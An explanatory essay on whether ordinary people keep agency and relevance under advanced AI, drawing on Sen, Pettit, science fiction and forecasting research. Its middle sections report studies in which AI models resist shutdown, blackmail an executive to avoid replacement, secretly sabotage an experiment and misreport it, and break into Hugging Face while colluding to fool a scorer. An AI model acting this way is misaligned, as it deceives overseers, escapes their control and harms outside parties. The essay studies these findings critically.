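# Human agency and relevance under advanced AI: which futures preserve them

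## What would it mean for ordinary people to keep agency and relevance?

The debate over human agency and artificial intelligence (AI) is about whether ordinary people would still shape their own lives and societies once machines can do most of what people do. It draws on moral philosophy, economics and political theory as well as AI research. Most public worry about AI concerns death, poverty or lost jobs, which are easy to notice. A loss of agency is harder to see because it could happen to people who stay healthy and rich. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of risks to civilisation, treats this loss as distinct from extinction, since humans might remain numerous and prosperous yet permanently lose any meaningful influence over where civilisation goes.

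Advanced AI here means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most tasks, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person or organisation in nearly every field. A system could meet either definition without being conscious or hostile, and while doing exactly what its owner asks. Advanced AI would let an employer or a government manage without most of the people it now depends on, though competent people could still, with effort, check the AI's work. It is doubtful that they could check a superintelligence's work. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued against rule by wise guardians partly on the ground that no human could know enough to deserve the role. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that a superintelligence might appear to know enough.

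Ruth is a hypothetical woman living some decades from now. An automated administration provides her with good food, a safe street, excellent medical care and endless things to watch, and nobody needs her to work. She votes, writes to officials, asks for a different flat and offers to help run the local school, but none of this changes what happens. Most days she is not unhappy. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a similar scenario, in which "happy slaves" let an AI pick their dinner, partner, job and candidate because deciding is tiring. Unlike them, Ruth still makes her own choices, but they have no effect.

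Ruth has welfare, meaning that her life goes well for her in health, safety, comfort and enjoyment. She lacks agency, the capacity to set goals, choose among real options and affect what happens. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of whether AI assistants support their users' agency, uses a similar definition, the capacity to shape one's future through deliberate action. Agency comes in degrees. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, divide it into seven capacities, including representing one's surroundings, pursuing goals, planning, and learning from the difference between the expected and actual results of one's actions. Ruth's mind works well by most of these measures, but she has nothing to learn from because no outcome ever depends on what she did. An account of agency based only on her mental capacities would miss this problem.

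Chai and Railton note that organised groups can have agency too. Collective agency is the capacity of a group, such as a citizenry, to decide shared matters and have the decision take effect. A person is relevant when others need their work, consent or cooperation. A conscript is highly relevant to his army but has very little agency, while a pensioner with savings and a vote may have plenty of agency although hardly anyone needs her. Still, agency and relevance tend to occur together, because a person whom others need can refuse them.

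### What Sen and Pettit would make of Ruth

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen distinguished welfare from agency in the way most later writers do. In his 1984 lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, he treated them as two perspectives on a person, neither of which can be reduced to the other. His clearest example comes from later lectures, *The Standard of Living* (1985). Someone who fights successfully for a cause, and perhaps dies for it, has achieved a great deal as an agent but may have done nothing for her own well-being. Ruth's case is the reverse, since she is well off but achieves little as an agent.

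Sen combines this distinction with a second one, between what people achieve and what they are free to achieve. Keleher (2014), in *Sen and Nussbaum*, sets out the four resulting categories, and Ruth does well in only one of them, achieved well-being. She does not achieve goals of her own, is not free to pursue them, and has little freedom even to choose which comfortable life she gets.

Suppose the administration improved, studied Ruth closely, and gave her whatever she would have chosen. Sen takes this possibility seriously because he thinks people can be free without exercising control themselves. He calls this "effective freedom", and it requires that whoever has control acts as the person would have chosen, because she would have chosen it. Keleher illustrates the condition with a chocolate cake. Alex gains effective freedom if Bailey bakes one because Alex wants it, but is only lucky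 if Bailey bakes it by mistake, using the wrong cake mix. The postal service is a more practical example, since people want their letters to arrive and would gain nothing from choosing the route each one takes.

So Sen's account allows people to hand many decisions to machines. By its standard, Ruth's original situation is wrong because her wishes play no part in it, and the improved one is better. But the account does set a limit, which Sen illustrates in *Human Rights and Capabilities* (2005) with a woman named Natasha, who would like to go out for the evening. Authoritarian guardians then order her out. She does what she had meant to do, but she still loses some freedom because they forced her to do it.

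The philosopher Philip Pettit would ask who could end the improved arrangement. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) describes freedom as not being subject to another's will, even a benevolent one. The liberal philosopher Isaiah Berlin pictured a free choice as a set of open doors. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at will. Even if he never does, anyone who walks through still depends on his permission, a condition Pettit calls domination.

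Ruth's situation closely resembles one in Pettit's *Capability and Freedom* (2001). An oil-rich ruler decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend his fortune on his poorest subjects. He provides food centres, foreign teachers, subsidised helicopters and flights to the best hospitals abroad, and anyone may decline all of it. Pettit grants that the subjects are far better off than before. But they have no power over the ruler, who may well continue though nothing obliges him to. Pettit then varies the story so that the subjects can improve their prospects further by flattering the ruler and his favourites. Most readers will find this version repellent. It shows that depending on favour does harm even while the benefits continue, because it gives people reason to ingratiate themselves. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* observes that, by Pettit's standard, even a perfectly benevolent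 superintelligent governor dominates citizens who have no effective means of contesting its decisions.

Sen doubted that this is all there is to freedom. In *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, Qizilbash recounts Sen's reply, which compares three situations a disabled woman might be in. In the first, nobody helps her and she cannot leave her house. In the second, willing volunteers always help her. In the third, she has well-paid servants who must obey her. On Pettit's account, she is unfree in the second situation as well as the first, because the volunteers can stop coming. Sen objects that with the volunteers' help she can leave her house.

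Sen is right that an administration that responds to Ruth is much better than one that ignores her, and a theory that missed this difference would be a poor guide to choosing between futures. But Pettit's worry becomes more serious as the helper becomes more powerful. A woman who relies on volunteers can complain or find others if they let her down, whereas Ruth depends on a single provider for everything, and it needs nothing from her. Sen's account is better for judging what Ruth can do now, and Pettit's is better for judging whether she can count on still being able to do it later.

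### Four levels at which people can keep or lose agency

Ruth has lost everything except comfort. Her case is a useful example, though it is rather unlikely to happen. Real losses could be limited to private life, livelihood, politics, or humanity's long-run direction, and a society might keep control over one of these while losing another.

Private life covers people's beliefs, relationships and daily choices. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, counts users as disempowered to the extent that their picture of reality is distorted or their value judgments and actions are not authentically their own. In its example, a person is deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. Without noticing the pressure, she drifts into a particular view of whether the economy or the environment should come first. She may still be fully able to think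 for herself, but she didn't do so in this case.

Livelihood concerns the terms on which people get what they live on. Keleher describes a woman with a nice house and plenty to eat who may not be free to choose her clothes or invite a guest, and who could lose the house when her husband dies. She has access to resources but no control over them. An employee whose boss can dismiss her at will is in a milder version of the same position, even if she has a full private life and an equal vote.

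People exercise collective agency mainly through politics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a colony whose imperial rulers mostly leave it alone. The colonists run their private lives with little interference but have no say in their government. In 1769, Joseph Priestley pointed out that a power able to take one penny from the American colonists could also take their last. If the colony wins independence, its new government may well pass more laws than the empire did, so the colonists would gain political agency but lose some latitude in their private lives.

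Humanity's long-run direction, the most remote of the four, covers what kind of civilisation people build, which technologies they release, and what they leave to whoever comes next. A country could hold honest elections about schools and taxes while automated research and investment settled these larger matters faster than any parliament could follow. Its citizens might feel no loss for a generation. Keeping agency at this level would not require people to watch everything; *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* explicitly allows for infrastructure that people neither supervise at every step nor fully understand.

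### Did ordinary people ever have control?

Many readers will feel that most people never had this kind of agency. Peasants did not choose their lords, one vote almost never decides a national election, and the public did not vote on whether to adopt the steam engine. If ordinary people have always lived with decisions that others made, readers can reasonably ask what AI could take from them.

Ordinary people's agency and relevance depend in good part on influence they have without exercising it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen accused Sen of holding an "athletic" ideal, in which a life goes well only if the person actively chooses most of it. Pettit, defending Sen, replied that citizens can constrain a government without acting, in three ways. Officials fear how people would react if they crossed a certain line. Activists press the interests of people, such as consumers or prisoners, who never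 attend a meeting but accept being represented in this way. And some rules subject those who govern to their own laws, so that they suffer when the governed do. Pettit calls the resulting freedom modest, which seems right, but it also distinguishes a neglected citizen from Ruth.

Each of these constraints depends on a condition. Fear of a reaction works only if the public can do something that hurts, such as stopping work or refusing to cooperate, and that ability depends on people's relevance. Because some people could organise a strike, those who never have also benefit.

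Keeping agency also means having a realistic prospect of regaining lost influence. Colonists have overthrown imperial rule, and workers without the vote have won it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines the permanent disempowerment of surviving humans as both losing influence and permanently lacking any realistic means of restoring it. Subjugated people in the past often lost their influence, but over the centuries they frequently had or gained a realistic means of restoring it.

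The objection is partly right. Influence has always been very unequal, and people whose government already ignores them have less political influence to lose. The objection is strongest for humanity's long-run direction, which ordinary people have influenced only loosely and indirectly. It is much weaker for livelihood and private life, where even people without a vote have often been able to bargain, leave, or keep their opinions to themselves.

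### Five questions to put to any future

Whether a proposed future would preserve agency depends on five questions: do people have real options, can they understand them, do their choices affect what happens, can the arrangement be reversed, and does this hold for most people?

The question about options is necessary because a common way of measuring welfare leaves them out. *Freedom of Choice* (Sen, 1987) points out that in standard economic theory, a consumer who loses every alternative except the one she would have picked anyway is exactly as well off as before. Anyone who senses that the consumer has lost something has a reason to count options separately. The word "real" matters because more options don't always give a person more agency. If Ruth already has forty thousand films to choose from, another ten thousand would do nothing for her agency.

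People can also have good options and not know it. Pettit argues that misleading someone about an option hinders her freedom, as removing or penalizing the option does. When an AI system draws up the list of options, people may be unable to spot what it left out. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) calls this danger agenda control, meaning power over which options reach the people who decide. Understanding in this sense means knowing enough to choose, which requires much less than knowing how the AI system works.

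Ruth's choices have effect if she would have got something different had she wanted it. Her contentment doesn't show that they do, because people adapt to their circumstances. Pettit borrows Berlin's argument that if freedom were only getting what one wants, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Qizilbash finds the same problem in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, where Nora concludes at the end of a comfortable marriage that she had taken on her husband's tastes, or pretended to, and had never been happy.

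Reversibility matters because people will hand many decisions to AI, often sensibly, and some of those decisions will turn out to be mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an example from Pettit that shows how delegation can be safe. Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can now frustrate her wishes on any given evening, but he does not dominate her. He holds the keys on her instructions, and she can get them back with a day's notice, an option Ruth does not have.

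The last question is how widely agency is distributed. Pettit proposes an "eyeball test": free people can look one another in the eye without reason for the fear or deference that comes from unequal power to interfere. He does not require equal wealth, and some of the free citizens he describes own private planes. But a future in which a few thousand owners of AI systems made all the decisions, and everyone else lived like Ruth, would fail his test badly, even though humans would be in charge. Asking about most people, rather than everyone, sets a standard that actual societies could meet, since none has yet secured agency for all its members.

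## What separates a science-fiction scenario from an evidence-based concern?

Ruth's comfortable and powerless life could be the setting for a novel, and so could most of the AI futures people worry about. The five questions show what a future would do to people's agency, but not whether it is at all likely to happen, so they cannot show which futures deserve concern.

### Why a story is weak evidence about the future

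Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, complained in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) that more than half the time he raised the subject, people first mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. Nobody thought the films were true, but people used them as if they were historical cases, objecting, for example, that a very smart AI had led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*.

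One problem with science-fiction scenarios is that storytellers choose events that entertain. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without another civilisation replacing it. Such an extinction may be much more likely than a robot invasion that human heroes fight off, but it would be less entertaining to watch.

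Correcting for that bias would not be enough, because a story has to settle on one outcome, whereas a forecast can spread probability over many. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which a hero aboard an alien spacecraft has a 30% probability of carrying a titanium sword, a 20% probability of carrying a crowbar and a 45% probability of carrying a black disc. This doesn't work as fiction, but an honest forecaster has to think in roughly this way. A novelist can't write "I don't know" and must decide every detail, including the colour of a character's earrings.

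Each detail added to a scenario makes the whole story less likely. The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first, so it can't be higher than the probability of either alone. Suppose a scenario has six parts: a company builds a superintelligence, it gets far ahead of its rivals, it has a goal its makers did not intend, it escapes their control, it raises a robot army, and a human resistance holds out for years. Even if each part has a generous 70% chance given all the earlier ones, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.7 to the sixth power, or about 12%. Four more equally likely details would bring it below 3%.

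Detail also makes a story feel more likely. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how probable it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave the higher probability, although its scenario was only one way relations could end.

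A general concern can be quite probable even when every particular story about it is unlikely. If people could lose most of their influence in five independent ways, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

Yudkowsky uses bits of evidence to explain why a film is a poor starting point for thinking about the future. Each bit doubles the odds in favour of a claim. He treats the scenario of *The Matrix* as a 100-bit proposition, roughly one possibility among 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits. It would take 98 bits to bring the odds to four to one against the scenario, and only seven more to bring them to 32 to one in favour. Nearly all of the evidence is therefore needed just to justify considering this scenario rather than countless others, and anyone who opens the discussion by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped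 that step. The same applies to cheerful fiction, such as Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which people live happily among much more capable machines.

### Three stories about lost agency

Writers imagined the loss of human agency long before anyone could build advanced AI. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies food, music, medicine and conversation at the press of a button. Over generations they lose the ability to live without it, and nobody understands the whole Machine because each specialist knows only one part. When it begins to fail, people get used to the worse music and the stinking bathwater, and they die when it stops altogether.

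Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) is about humanoid robots whose one directive is to serve people, obey them and guard them from harm. The robots apply it so zealously that they take away cars and sharp tools and operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. Their inventor cannot stop them because he put the directive beyond human interference, fearing that people would otherwise turn the robots into weapons.

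In Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952), people lose their work to machines that never rebel or disobey. Engineers record a skilled machinist's movements on tape and use the tape to run the lathes without him, and managers automate one occupation after another in much the same way. Most people have a decent house and plenty of appliances, but they can work only in the army or on a public works crew. They eventually revolt and smash the machines, and then some of them happily start repairing the wreckage.

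The mechanisms in Forster's and Vonnegut's stories also apply outside them. People who stop practising a skill lose it, and a society that has lost every skill needed for a task can't easily reverse the decision to hand that task to machines. Employers replace workers when a machine is cheaper, and workers whom nobody needs have less bargaining power. Neither claim depends on an invention that would have surprised a reader in 1952. Williamson's mechanism, a badly chosen goal that no one can correct, needs much stronger assumptions. It requires robots so capable that all of humanity can't resist them, and an inventor who deliberately ruled out changes, which few real developers would have a reason to do.

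All three stories also feature a man who notices what is happening and tries to resist, because there would be little plot without him. A real loss of agency might happen without anyone noticing and resisting it.

### Four tests for a serious concern

A concern deserves more attention the better it does on four tests. First, someone can describe a mechanism, a chain of causes that makes sense without a story's characters and plot. Second, people have observed a smaller or earlier version of the problem. Third, the concern predicts a sign that could fail to appear, so the people who hold it could find out they were wrong. Fourth, the people whose actions would lead to the bad outcome have incentives to take those actions. A concern can fail a test and still be serious. In 1940 nobody had seen a nuclear explosion of any size, but physicists could describe the mechanism, and governments at war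 had strong incentives to build a bomb.

A robot uprising in the style of *The Terminator* does badly on these tests, though not as badly as its reputation suggests. In an essay defending the comparison, the blogger skluug points out that Skynet, the film's military computer, attacks because it identifies people as a threat, and in the sequel because they try to switch it off. Critics often overlook such motives and complain that the machines in these films simply hate people. The underlying argument is that people may eventually build AI more powerful than themselves, and that it may not share their goals. This is a coherent mechanism for a conflict. But it doesn't imply armies of humanoid robots or a long war that people have a fair chance of winning, and nobody has observed a precursor of either. Militaries have an incentive to buy autonomous weapons, but not ones that turn on them. The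 uprising does worst on the predicted sign, because if the machines will behave perfectly until they strike, nothing that happens beforehand could count against the prediction.

A slow loss of human influence is closer to an evidence-based concern. It could happen through many separate decisions to replace people with AI, even if no AI were hostile. Some researchers call this process gradual disempowerment. Each firm or agency has an incentive to make such a decision because it expects to save money or get better results. There are also possible precursors. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that developers increasingly permit AI agents to act without human input, and cite an agent that runs a profitable shop inside an office. If the concern is right, people will overrule AI less often as organisations adopt it, and will find it harder to take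 decisions back. If AI spread widely and neither happened, the concern would look mistaken. The precursors are ambiguous, however. An AI shopkeeper might be an early step towards Vonnegut's Ilium, or it might matter no more than a vending machine, and plenty of past automation gave people more options than they had before.

### Would an AI system resist being shut down?

AI that resists shutdown is the hardest of these cases to judge, because researchers have tested it directly and disagree about what the results mean. The usual argument is that a system with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running. Thorstad (2026) replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a system may have several goals at once, including respect for what people want, and these could outweigh any reason to stay on. Many goals would also suffer badly in a catastrophe, so a system that resists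 shutdown in the middle of a minor task might still accept it when the alternative is disaster. Developers don't want an AI that refuses to be turned off, but their incentives indirectly favor one because they want AI that keeps working when something gets in its way.

The best-known precursor is *Agentic misalignment* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It tested 16 models from several companies in the role of Alex, an email agent at a fictional firm, with instructions to promote American interests. The emails showed that an executive named Kyle was having an affair and planned to replace Alex that afternoon with a system that had different goals. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of 100 trials. With the same prompt, the rate was 80% for GPT-4.1, 15% for GPT-4o and zero for Llama 4 Maverick. When the replacement had the same goals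 as Alex, Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed him 86% of the time, but GPT-4.1 never did. No model blackmailed anyone in control runs with neither a threat nor a conflict over goals.

The 96% is the probability of blackmail given the details of this scenario. The researchers had repeatedly rewritten the prompts to make harmful behaviour by two Claude models more likely. The emails ruled out alternatives by implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that nobody could reach the board in time, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. The probability of such blackmail in a real office also depends on how often an AI agent ends up in that position, and Anthropic knew of no real case.

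Small changes to the setup can also greatly change the results. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reviews an experiment with ten models in which blackmail fell from 38.73% to 1.21% when the agent had an outside channel for raising its concerns. But the tests may understate the problem if models behave better when they recognise a test. When Anthropic's researchers told Claude Opus 4 to work out first whether its situation was real, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the trials where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded it was in a test. The researchers add that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour.

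Thorstad looks most closely at an experiment that involved no secrets or threats. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got around the script 88% to 95% of the time and kept answering. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 2% or less for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

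Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will too. He denies that this is much evidence about situations where resistance would be catastrophic. The maths task was harmless, the evidence came from a single study, and the persistent cases came mostly from one model. A team at Google DeepMind also eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to shut down, and separately by explaining why. His criticism seems fair. The experiments show that the behaviour exists and that ordinary safety training did not reliably prevent it, but we can't sensibly estimate from them how often it would occur where it mattered.

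### Did stories about evil AI cause the blackmail?

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers offered an explanation in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026). They observe that Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chat, with no examples of the model acting on its own with software tools. They think that in a situation this training had not covered, Claude fell back on pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and so treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued as an AI character would. They write that it had "most likely" learned from science fiction how AI characters behave.

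Anthropic made the same claim to a much larger audience on X. *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026) reports that the company believed the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and ...". If Anthropic is right, Claude too had generalised from fictional evidence.

Kutasov and colleagues measured how well different kinds of training reduced the bad behaviour. They first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations much like those in the tests, and its average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also had the assistant reason about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. They got the same improvement by training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, with a dataset one twenty-eighth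 the size of their largest set of test-like examples. In another experiment, they trained a model on stories about AI behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the principles it wants Claude to follow. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

The claim that Claude learned blackmail from science fiction is an inference. These experiments show that training on stories about well-behaved AIs helps, which is some evidence that a model's expectations about AI characters affect what it does. But a fix can work without revealing what caused the problem. Nobody removed the science fiction from Claude's training data and retrained it to see whether the blackmail stopped. Claude could have learned the same behaviour from thrillers in which a desperate human employee discovers the boss's secret.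 *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a critical essay whose title refers to ideas that come true because people spread them, adds that the most effective method in the study was training on ethical advice, not the stories.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to running the missing experiment. They trained small language models from scratch on different selections of text, then gave them thousands of scenarios, each with a good and a bad option. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad option 45% of the time. Filtering out most text about AI reduced this to 31%. Adding documents about AI behaving badly raised it to 51%, and adding documents about AI behaving well cut it to 9%. On scenarios that the added documents did not cover, the bad examples made no difference, but the good ones still greatly reduced bad choices.

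So what models read about AI does seem to affect how they behave. The experiment does not show how much of this is due to fiction, because the filter also removed news, commentary and safety research. It also gives little reason to stop writing about the dangers, since after further training, the model that had read extra documents about bad AI misbehaved less than the one that had read only ordinary web text. AI Futures Project's *Against misalignment as self-fulfilling* responds to critics' calls to keep quiet about such dangers, and likewise finds little cause for alarm about discussing them.

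Whatever its source, the blackmail has mostly disappeared from the newest models. According to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. *From 8B to Frontier*, a study of 22 models from nine developers, also found that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had largely stopped blackmailing, though they have become very good at telling a test from real use. This concern therefore passes the third test, because the sign it predicted could fail to appear, and did in these models.

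That is good news, but a model that scores perfectly on a famous test may still misbehave in other situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. Kutasov and colleagues report that it still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in the models of summer 2026 and found several. In one simulation, a model secretly disabled an experiment it had objected to and reported that the run had succeeded. They searched hard for such cases and ran each scenario only 20 times per model, so their results show that these failures can happen but don't measure how common they are.

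### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, something similar happened outside a simulation. OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible, when many of the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were communicating through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how to fool the automated scorer. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and took part anyway.

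This is a much better precursor than the blackmail because nobody scripted it. It shows that AI agents can coordinate against their developer's wishes and harm an outside company, but not that they wanted to survive or take power. The investigators' account of the motive is also less certain than their account of the actions, because they had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read and relied heavily on AI agents that often made mistakes.

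Motives are easy to get wrong even with full access. That same month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real systems during security exercises. It said the models appeared to have done so because they believed they were in a simulation, but later concluded that it should not have made such a strong claim based on Claude's stated beliefs. When researchers replayed one model's run with clearer signs that the targets were real, it mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

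### Does the science-fiction label settle anything?

The artist and researcher Dejan Grba thinks that most speculation about advanced AI is worthless as a guide to policy. In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), he argues that science fiction has made certain ideas familiar and attractive to engineers whether or not they are valid. Without a precise definition of intelligence, nobody can say how close superintelligence is. Its arrival would be a unique event, so there are no earlier cases to check a forecast against. Grba criticises Bostrom in particular for treating the possibility of superintelligence as obvious, and sees no reason why software built to pursue a fixed goal would start seeking domination on its own.

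He also asks who benefits from these warnings. Leading AI companies say the technology could be catastrophic and argue that only a few firms with strong internal controls, such as themselves, should have a licence to build it. In his view, talk of catastrophe draws attention away from the flawed systems already in use and the growing power of the companies that sell them.

This has some merit. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point of the blackmail exercise was to have something "visceral" to describe to policymakers. Even the independent investigators of the Hugging Face attack depended on the company they were investigating. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used roughly $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

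Still, a company can profit from a warning that is true. Its interest is a good reason to want evidence from outsiders, and some now exists, including the study of 22 models. Grba was also writing before the Hugging Face attack, in which agents adopted an aim that nobody had given them, though the attack fell far short of domination. His point about unique events remains a strong objection to confident forecasts of superintelligence, but it is a much weaker objection to concerns about a slow loss of influence, where each step resembles past events and people can measure it. Grba himself worries that a handful of companies will acquire power that nobody can hold to account, which is also a concern about lost agency.

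A cruder version of the criticism is that these concerns sound like science fiction. skluug replies that stories about rogue AI are popular because their premises are plausible, and that the same premises make the real concern plausible. We would expect this resemblance if the danger were real, so it can't refute the danger. By Yudkowsky's argument, the resemblance doesn't confirm the danger either, regardless of how well science-fiction writers have predicted the future.

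A more careful sceptic would object that a scenario depends on things that so far exist only in fiction. This is often a good reason to set a scenario aside, as with faster-than-light travel. But the objection is about mechanisms and precursors, so the sceptic has to make it case by case and keep it up to date. Until recently, for example, hundreds of AI agents secretly organising a break-in at another company would have been found only in fiction.

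## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

Events like the attack on Hugging Face encourage the common belief that technology generally arrives sooner than expected. If it did, people would have less time to protect their agency than forecasts suggest, and anyone who called a danger remote would deserve little trust.

Some famous examples support the belief. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone hoping to get power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Nine years later, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. In 1956 Britain's Astronomer Royal, Richard Woolley, dismissed space travel as "utter bilge", and the Soviet Union launched Sputnik the following year. The price of electricity from new large solar plants fell by almost 90% between 2009 and 2019, while the International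 Energy Agency kept publishing scenarios in which solar installation grew far more slowly than it did.

Technologies that came late or hardly came at all are just as easy to find. Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* quotes two failed forecasts by the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. In 1949 Clarke expected robot explorers "dotted all over Mars" by 1983, and in 1960 he imagined huge factories using cheap fusion power to extract metals from the sea, perhaps before 2000. The century ended without a commercial fusion plant. In the 1960s Boeing expected supersonic jets to take over passenger travel, so it designed the 747 so that airlines could turn it into a freighter. Only fourteen Concordes flew for airlines. They entered service in 1976, and the last one retired in 2003, when hundreds of 747s were still carrying passengers.

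Space travel came much sooner than Woolley expected and much later than Clarke expected, so whether it came earlier than forecast depends on whose forecast we use.

### Why a list of famous misses proves little

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, wanted to know how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more. It found that in most arguments on the subject, people who think long-range forecasting is possible list some forecasts that look prescient, and people who think it is hopeless list some that failed badly. We can't tell from either list how many other forecasts there were. We remember Rutherford's remark because it was wrong, but nobody collects doubts that proved correct, such as doubts that we would all be hibernating by now.

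Even a complete collection of forecasts would be hard to grade. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Forecasters also seldom gave probabilities, so it is hard to tell whether someone who got half their predictions right did badly, having been 90% sure of each one, or did well, having been 50% sure. A high score may only mean that the predictions were easy, which is difficult to check decades later unless somebody asked other people the same questions at the time.

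Several researchers have taken large sets of old forecasts and scored every one they could. The share they scored as correct ranges from under 10% to nearly 90%, and much of the variation comes from how they defined success.

### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that about 45% of these forecasts were judged accurate. Eight judges with scientific and industrial backgrounds rated each forecast "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" or "What?", and a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay".

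The judges gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. They gave their worst to human hibernation, nuclear explosives for digging and mining, and cheap defence against ballistic missiles. Across the whole list, about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, but no more than half were in the other eight fields, which included aerospace, materials and health. Albright suggested that computers and communications were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so a forecaster could extend the trend.

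Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on the question, thinks the larger failure was overconfidence. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates that these innovations were very likely, but fewer than half came true. Their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, suggests how likely they meant. They would accept even-money bets on those, "give or take a factor of five", which means odds between one to five and five to one, or probabilities between about 17% and 83%. If they thought everything on the first list was more likely than that, they were at least 83% sure of each item.

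The futurist Andy Hines was surprised by the low score and graded the list himself. He found that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25% had come close. A lenient grader could therefore give the list 74% and a strict one 45%, even if they mostly agreed about what had happened.

### Predicting whether and predicting when

Much of the disagreement between studies disappears when we separate forecasts that something will happen from forecasts of when it will. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) counted a forecast as successful only if the event occurred within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 about 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. About 38% of the forecasts that looked up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14%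 of those that looked further.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found much higher accuracy. They collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020, nearly all from the 1990s, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to score how far each had come true. The average was 0.76 out of 1. The correct forecasts included robot scout vehicles and swarms of armed drones, and some came from a novel, Ralph Peters's *The War in 2020*. As in Albright's study, forecasts about information technology were more accurate, averaging 0.87 against 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles.

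This test was much easier to pass, though. A technology counted if, by the deadline, anyone in the world had a fully tested prototype, was selling it, or was using it experimentally. Many of the drones and robots that passed therefore don't show that armies had changed how they fought. Forecasts were also scored only on whether a technology would exist by the deadline, not on when it would arrive, so a score of 76% is compatible with the 14% that Fye and colleagues found.

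Their study also found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were best at predicting when. The predicted dates were too early about as often as they were too late, which is evidence against the belief that technology generally arrives sooner than forecast.

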